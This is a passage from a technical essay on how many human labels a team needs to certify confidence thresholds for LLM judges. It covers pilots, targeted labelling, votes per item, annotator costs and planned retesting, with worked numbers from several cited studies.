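| GPT-4, AlpacaEval | Simulated Annotators | 0.217 → 0.095 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| GPT-4, summaries | Simulated Annotators | 0.196 → 0.039 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Simulated Annotators | 0.374 → 0.075 | 0.46 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | Bidirectional | 0.239 → 0.143 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
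| Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | Bidirectional | 0.234 → 0.174 | 0.70 → 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | Bidirectional | 0.138 → 0.112 | 0.735 → 0.736 |

Calibration error fell in every row, but the ranking sometimes hardly changed. On Chatbot Arena, Llama-3.1-70B would gain almost no coverage from the second run.

Badshah and colleagues also compared the bidirectional score directly with Simulated Annotators, and the bidirectional score ranked items better in all six tests (for example, 0.78 against 0.60 for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench). They used the coarse vote count for Simulated Annotators here too, so the comparison probably understates how well that method performs.

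A modest improvement in ranking can save many labels. In the bell-curve model from earlier, a judge with 77.8% overall agreement and an AUROC of 0.72 covers about 9% of items at a true risk of 5%. With an AUROC of 0.76, it covers about 20%. Certifying either threshold with 80% power takes about 130 accepted items, which means labelling roughly 1,440 random items in the first case and 650 in the second.

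### Training a score takes labels too

The largest gains in coverage came from training. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the judge, to predict whether each verdict was correct. On HotpotQA at α = 10%, the adapter raised coverage from 4% to 44%, whereas increasing the calibration set from 500 to 1,500 labels left it at 4%. On PopQA at α = 5%, the adapter raised coverage from 0% to 71%.

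It didn't help everywhere. On TriviaQA at α = 5%, coverage fell from 12% to 0%. A simpler version, a small network that reads the judge's internal state, reduced TriviaQA coverage at α = 10% from 63% to 14%.

Badshah and colleagues used the same 1,000 labels, again supplied by another language model, to train the adapter and calibrate the thresholds. They split the labels into five parts and scored each part with an adapter trained on the other four, so no item's own label influenced its score. This prevents the most obvious kind of overfitting, but it doesn't restore the exact guarantee. Each label still affects the scores of other items, so the accepted verdicts are no longer independent. The calibration scores also come from five different adapters, and a threshold that suits those five may not suit the one the team finally uses.

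The clean solution is to train the adapter on some labels and calibrate on others. Using 1,000 for each doubles the budget, but the team could instead split 1,000 labels in half. On HotpotQA at α = 15%, cutting the calibration set from 1,000 to 500 labels lowered coverage by 8 points, while the adapter raised it by 27, so the split would probably be worthwhile even though an adapter trained on 500 labels would be weaker. On TriviaQA at α = 10%, the smaller calibration set lowered coverage by 9 points and the adapter raised it by only 7.

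Training labels can be cheaper than calibration labels. They don't have to come from people or from a random sample of the items the judge will evaluate, because the guarantee depends only on the calibration set. A team could use old evaluations or labels from a stronger model. The same sources could help train the learned score from Jin and colleagues, which needs labels that show where the judge was right and wrong.

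### Labelling only the confident region

If a team will never test a threshold below 0.80, labels on items with a confidence of 0.60 enter no bound. It can avoid paying for them:

1. Choose the candidate thresholds, using the judge's scores on a separate batch of unlabelled items.
2. Run the judge on a large new sample of unlabelled items and discard those below the lowest candidate.
3. Draw a random sample from the rest, and have people label it.
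4. Test the thresholds in order, from strictest to loosest.

The next table applies this to the worked example from the previous section, in which the risk is 0.02 + 0.18c at coverage c and α = δ = 10%. It uses the normal approximation and assumes the team tests a single, well-chosen threshold.

| Labels | Random, even chance | Targeted, even chance | Random, 80% chance | Targeted, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
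| 200 | none | about 29% | none | about 22% |
| 500 | about 26% | about 35% | none | about 29% |
| 1,000 | about 33% | about 38% | about 23% | about 34% |
| 2,000 | about 37% | about 40% | about 31% | about 37% |

Targeting helps most when labels are scarce, because without it a stricter threshold leaves fewer labels, which widens the margin and pushes the threshold higher still. With 200 targeted labels, the team has 200 labelled accepted items at whichever threshold it chooses. Targeting saves much less at high coverage. If the judge accepts 90% of items, it avoids only a tenth of the labels.

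The team has to commit to a region before it sees any labels. If it later wants a lower threshold, it needs new labels from the items it skipped. It also can't estimate the judge's overall risk, so it can't work out how much abstention is unavoidable.

### Why the sample has to be random

Filtering by confidence is safe because the judge's score for an item doesn't depend on the human label. If the thresholds are fixed in advance, each item in a random sample of the accepted items therefore has probability R(λ) of being a disagreement, as the binomial test requires. The same holds at any stricter threshold, because the labelled items that meet it are a random sample of all the items that meet it.

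Hand-picking the items to label can certify a threshold that should fail. Suppose 80% of the items above a threshold are easy, with a risk of 5%, and 20% are hard, with a risk of 40%. The overall risk is 12%, so the threshold should fail at α = 10%. With 130 random labels, it passes about 2% of the time. If the annotators skip the hard items because they take too long, the labelled sample has a risk of 5% and the threshold passes about 80% of the time, and labelling more items this way would make it pass even more often.

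Calibrating on an easier dataset has the same effect. Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE on RewardBench with a 10% risk target. When they applied the thresholds to other benchmarks, the risk for Qwen2.5-32B was 19% on MT-Bench and 20% on Chatbot Arena.

Leaving out ties is a less obvious case. Badshah and colleagues, following Jung and colleagues, removed comparisons on which people had no preference. This is a sensible way to get yes-or-no labels, but nobody can identify a tie until a person has looked at the comparison. The guarantee therefore covers only comparisons with a clear human preference, while a judge in use will also be given ties.

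Accepting noisier labels to save money can also reduce coverage. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, SCOPE's coverage with Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 15%. A flip usually turns an agreement into a disagreement, so a true risk of 5.6% looks like 10%. With 10% of labels flipped, even a perfect judge would appear wrong 10% of the time, and coverage fell to 20% or less in every test.

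Some methods collect human labels for the items where the model is least confident. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) builds a dataset with few errors by keeping the model's labels where it is confident and getting expert labels for the rest. A judge would abstain on the items the experts label, so those labels are of little use for certifying a threshold above the items' confidence scores.

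A team can still favour some items if it controls the chance of labelling each one. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) develops policies for choosing, item by item, whether to request a label, while keeping to a budget and a valid risk guarantee. In its experiments, these policies needed fewer labels than simple baselines. The usual correction for unequal chances is to weight each label by one over its chance of selection, so an item with a 50% chance counts twice. The weighted losses are no longer yes-or-no, so the exact binomial test doesn't apply, and the team would need something like a betting bound.

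## How should one set a label budget for a new judge?

Suppose a team wants 90% agreement at a 10% error level and plans to let the judge handle the most confident half of the items. If the true disagreement rate in that half is 6%, the team needs about 430 randomly sampled labels for an 80% chance of passing, or about 215 if it filters by confidence first and labels only items from that half. If the true rate is 8%, these numbers rise to about 1,880 and 940. A pilot of 50 to 100 labels is too small to distinguish 6% from 8%, so most of the difficulty in budgeting is in estimating the rate from the pilot.

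### The budget, step by step

The team first runs the judge on a large batch of unlabelled items and sets the threshold at the median score. This gives 50% coverage without using any labels.

The team then runs a pilot in which people label 100 items above the threshold, and the judge disagrees with them on six. If the true risk is 6%, the power formula gives a sample size of about 215 accepted items. If the team filters out items below the threshold first, it only has to label those 215. Labeling random items instead would take about 430 labels on average, or about 460 for a 90% chance of getting at least 215 accepted items.

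With 215 items, the exact test allows 15 disagreements, and a threshold with a risk of 6% passes about 78% of the time. This falls short of 80% because the number of disagreements allowed must be a whole number. With 225 items, the test allows 16 disagreements, and the same threshold passes about 80% of the time.

With the pilot labels included, the filtered plan needs about 315 labels in total. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) similarly divides the human labels for a group of AI judges into one set for ranking the judges, one for fitting the rule that combines them and one for choosing the final version. Adding the pilot labels to the certification set would save money but bias the result in the judge's favour. The team went ahead with this threshold because the pilot looked good, so the pilot labels are more favourable than a fresh sample would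 be.

### How far to trust the pilot

The next table shows what a 6% pilot result implies about the true risk. The range uses exact binomial bounds that leave out 10% at each end. The last three columns are approximate and assume that every risk was equally plausible before the pilot, which is a little pessimistic.

| Accepted pilot items | Disagreements | Range for the true risk | Chance the risk exceeds 10% | Chance of passing with 215 items | Chance of passing with 400 items |
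|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 2.2% to 12.9% | 24% | 51% | 58% |
| 100 | 6 | 3.2% to 10.3% | 11% | 59% | 68% |
| 200 | 12 | 3.9% to 8.8% | 3% | 66% | 77% |

A plan that uses a 50-item pilot to target 80% power therefore has roughly an even chance of passing. A pilot that labels 100 random items is no better than the 50-item pilot in the first row, because only about 50 of its items are above the threshold.

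One remedy is to plan for a higher risk than the pilot found. Planning for 7% instead of 6% nearly doubles the budget, to about 400 accepted items, but adds only 7 to 11 percentage points to the chance of passing. Much of the remaining chance of failure comes from the possibility that the judge's true risk is close to or above 10%, where extra labels help little or not at all.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, warns of the same problem in a different kind of study, where the number of human reviews depends on a pilot estimate of how well the judge predicts human ratings. If that estimate is too high, the study ends up with too few reviews. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of values. The range is more useful for a confidence threshold. A team that sees its budget rise from 215 to 940 labels as the assumed risk goes from 6%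 to 8% may decide that 50% coverage is too ambitious.

A fallback threshold is probably a better use of money than a much larger sample. Suppose the team lists two thresholds in advance, one that covers 20% of all items and one that covers 50%, and tests them in that order. About 86 of the 215 filtered labels will also be above the stricter threshold. If the risk there is 3%, that threshold passes about 88% of the time, and the team can then use it even if the looser one fails.

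The fallback lowers the chance of certifying the 50% threshold from 78% to somewhere between 69% and 78%, because in the other 12% of samples the procedure stops before it reaches that threshold. The fallback still seems worthwhile when the only evidence for the 6% figure is a small pilot.

It is better to choose the coverage first, because picking the threshold with the fewest pilot disagreements would make the risk estimate too low on average.

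### More items or more votes per item?

The sample size in the binomial test is the number of items, so if three people label each of 215 items, the team pays for 645 annotations but has a sample of 215.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) provides a real example. An AI judge decided whether AI agents had declined to carry out a task, and three people rated the same 200 responses. The judge differed from the majority on 4 of them. The exact upper bound at δ = 10% is about 4.0%. Treating the 600 annotations as 600 items with 12 disagreements would give about 2.9%, which is too low. (The rubric changed several times during this validation process. If the same 200 responses guided the changes, even the 4.0% bound is too optimistic.)

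The extra votes make each label the majority view of three people instead of one person's view. This may lower the judge's measured disagreement, because a single careless or unusual vote no longer decides the label.

How much a majority vote lowers the judge's measured disagreement rate depends on why people disagree. Suppose every item has a clear favourite, each vote goes against it 10% of the time, and the judge misses the favourite on 2% of items. Measured against single votes, the judge's disagreement rate is 11.6%, so collecting more labels can't make it meet a 10% target. Measured against the majority of three votes, the rate is 4.7%, and about 115 items give 80% power.

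Suppose instead that people are unanimous on 80% of items and evenly split on the other 20%, and that the judge is right on all the unanimous ones. With one vote per item, its disagreement rate is 10%. Collecting three votes per item would triple the team's costs but leave the rate at 10%, because the majority on an evenly split item is equally likely to go either way.

A pilot with several votes per item can help tell these cases apart, but the usual summary, the majority's average share of the votes, is easy to misread. In the ChatArena sample for which Jung and colleagues gathered several votes per item, the majority answer took 81.5% of the votes on items where their method abstained, compared with the 90.2% mentioned earlier for accepted items. The 81.5% indicates weaker consensus than it may seem to, because the majority always has at least two votes out of three. Purely random voting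 would average 75% with three annotators and 69% with five.

The 645 annotations in the worked budget could instead cover 645 accepted items with one vote each, which would give 80% power at a risk of about 7.6%. Judged by annotation count alone, three votes per item are therefore worthwhile only if they lower the measured risk from more than 7.6% to 6%.

The team can also get a majority of three with fewer votes by collecting two per item and asking a third person only if the first two disagree. If they agree, a third vote can't change the result. If each vote has a 10% chance of differing from the label most annotators would choose, this takes about 2.2 votes per item instead of three, or about 470 annotations for 215 items.

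Studies disagree on whether to label more items or collect more ratings per item, mostly because they measure different things. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) ranked machine-translation systems using nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. It recommends one rating per item, so that a fixed budget covers as many items as possible. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons between two AI models can be more reproducible with as many as 100 responses per item.

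*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the difference. In its simulated comparisons between two models, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 annotations and up to 500 votes per item, the best split between items and raters depended on the metric. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises the result as follows. Adding items helps more than adding raters if the aim is to match the majority vote, whereas capturing the full range of opinion takes many raters per item. Certifying a threshold is closer to the first aim. None of these studies tested a limit on disagreement risk, though, so they support the general preference for more items but not any particular number.

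The choice shouldn't rest on cost alone. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a rating instruction has more than one valid reading, and notes that evaluators normally collapse several ratings into a single "gold" label. If half of the annotators read "helpful" one way and half another, a majority vote hides the disagreement without resolving it. Rewriting the instruction before the pilot may help more than paying for extra votes.

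### What the labels might cost

Jung and colleagues paid their annotators $15 an hour. They recruited people with a bachelor's degree and fluent English, and gave them a ten-item qualification test, which 21 passed. They told annotators to compare the two answers carefully and check facts with outside tools if necessary.

If each comparison takes four minutes (an illustrative assumption, not a figure from their study), one annotation costs $1. The filtered plan then costs $215 and the random plan $430, plus $100 for the pilot. If the true risk is 8%, the filtered plan costs $940 and the random plan $1,880. Three votes on each of 215 items cost $645. At $1 per annotation, Jung and colleagues' three to five votes on each of 600 ChatArena items would have cost $1,800 to $3,000, before platform fees and the qualification test.

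Experts cost far more, up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists according to *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026). At that rate and four minutes a label, 215 labels would cost about $7,200 and 1,880 about $63,000, and some medical tasks take hours. A team paying $1 a label might reasonably skip the filtering and label random items, but at $33 a label filtering is clearly worthwhile.

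### If the threshold fails

Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 17 of the 215 items, two more than the test allows. The threshold fails, even though the observed disagreement rate of 7.9% is below the target. Labelling another 215 items and testing all 430 together would break the guarantee, as labelling in stages does, because it would give a bad threshold a second chance to pass.

A threshold with a true risk of 10% has about an 8% chance of passing with one test and about a 13% chance with two. If the team kept adding labels and testing at the same δ, a threshold with a risk of exactly 10% would eventually pass, and one slightly above 10% would pass far more often than δ allows.

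Throwing away the old labels and starting again doesn't fix this, because two separate tests, each with a 10% chance of certifying a bad threshold, have up to a 19% chance of certifying at least one.

The team can have a second chance if it plans for one. For example, it could commit to these steps before labelling anything:

1. Label 220 accepted items and test the threshold at δ = 5%, which allows 14 disagreements.
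2. If it fails, label 220 more and test all 440 at δ = 5%, which allows 33.

The two error levels add up to 10%, so the overall guarantee holds. By a normal approximation with a correction for skew, a threshold with a risk of 6% passes the first test about 66% of the time and one of the two at least 92% of the time. The team uses about 295 labels on average. A single test with 300 labels at δ = 10% would pass about 86% of the time, so planning for two tests is a good choice for a team that can occasionally collect 440 labels. The betting test described earlier allows a check after every label, but it usually needs more labels than the exact test.

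A team may also respond to a failure by improving the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises researchers whose judge agrees poorly with people to check any improved version on held-out labels, never on the study data. Fresh labels keep the team from fitting the new judge to the test, but each new attempt is another chance for a judge that is too risky to pass. If a team tries five versions that are all slightly too risky, each on fresh labels at δ = 10%, the chance that at least one passes can reach 41%.

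To cover several attempts, the team can allocate half of δ to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on, which keeps the total from exceeding δ. At a risk of 6%, the first attempt then needs about 300 accepted items for 80% power, and the second needs about 390.

### Why advice about average scores doesn't transfer

Several recent papers give much smaller label counts for AI judges, and a team could easily mistake them for certification budgets. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a study, and the paper's accompanying software, evalstats, does not report judge-corrected statistics with fewer than 15. Kim gives an example in which 65 human reviews are enough.

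These numbers are for estimating an average, such as the mean human rating of a chatbot's answers or the difference between two chatbots. The judge scores every item, people score a random subset, and the subset shows how far the judge's average is from the human one. The judge's scores add information because they partly predict the human scores. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that the combined data is worth as

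$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N_{\mathrm{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{N_{\mathrm{lab}}}{N}\right)},$$

where N_lab is the number of items people label, N is the number the judge scores, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With 30 human labels, 1,000 judge scores and ρ² = 0.4, the result is about 49. Kim's example works backwards from a target of 200. If the judge rates 2,000 items and ρ² is 0.7, 65 human reviews estimate the mean as precisely as 200 would without the judge.

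The same saving isn't available for certification, because the unknown quantity is how often the judge is wrong. The judge's verdicts can stand in for some human ratings when the team wants to know how good the chatbot is. They can't stand in for human ratings when the team wants to know whether to believe the verdicts. (A second model that predicted the judge's mistakes could help, but as the section on power explained, it would have to be very accurate.)

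The table shows what would happen if a team reused these numbers for the worked example, with a true risk of 6% and α = δ = 10%.

| Advice | Human labels | What they estimate | Chance of certifying with that many accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| evalstats floor | 15 | Corrected mean or difference | 0% |
| Arawjo's recommendation | 30 | Corrected mean or difference | 16% |
| Kim's example | 65 | Mean human rating | 45% |

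Labels can also be unsuitable because their mix of correct and incorrect answers differs from the mix in real use. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge that makes mistakes to estimate what share of a model's answers are correct. In one example, about 200 labels produce a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points, but half of those labels are for answers that people marked correct and half for answers they marked incorrect. The judge errs on 10% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, so it disagrees with people on 20% of this balanced sample. If 90% of the answers in real use are correct, its disagreement risk there is 12%.

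*Metric Match*, by Unell and colleagues, has a similar limitation. It estimates the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores. It draws 20 random subsets of items and sends people the one on which the judge's correlation with other AI models is closest to its value on the full dataset. This required 32.5% fewer annotations than random selection. However, the selected subset isn't a simple random sample, so the binomial test doesn't apply. Correlation also differs from agreement, since a judge that always scores one point higher than people correlates perfectly with them but never agrees with them. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derive a bound on the number of labels needed to estimate the intraclass correlation, another measure of reliability. That bound doesn't limit disagreement risk either.

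A certified threshold doesn't make the judge's average scores accurate. Suppose people prefer model A's answer in half of the accepted comparisons, and the judge disagrees with them on 10% of them. If all of those disagreements favour model A, the judge's scores will give A a 60% win rate. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when the usual agreement statistics were between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers often call "almost perfect".

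A team that wants both a certified threshold and a fair comparison of two models therefore has to correct the comparison separately. This is one reason to pay for 430 random labels instead of 215 filtered ones. The team can also use the random labels to correct the judge's average over all items, which it can't do with the filtered ones because they provide no information about the half on which the judge abstains.
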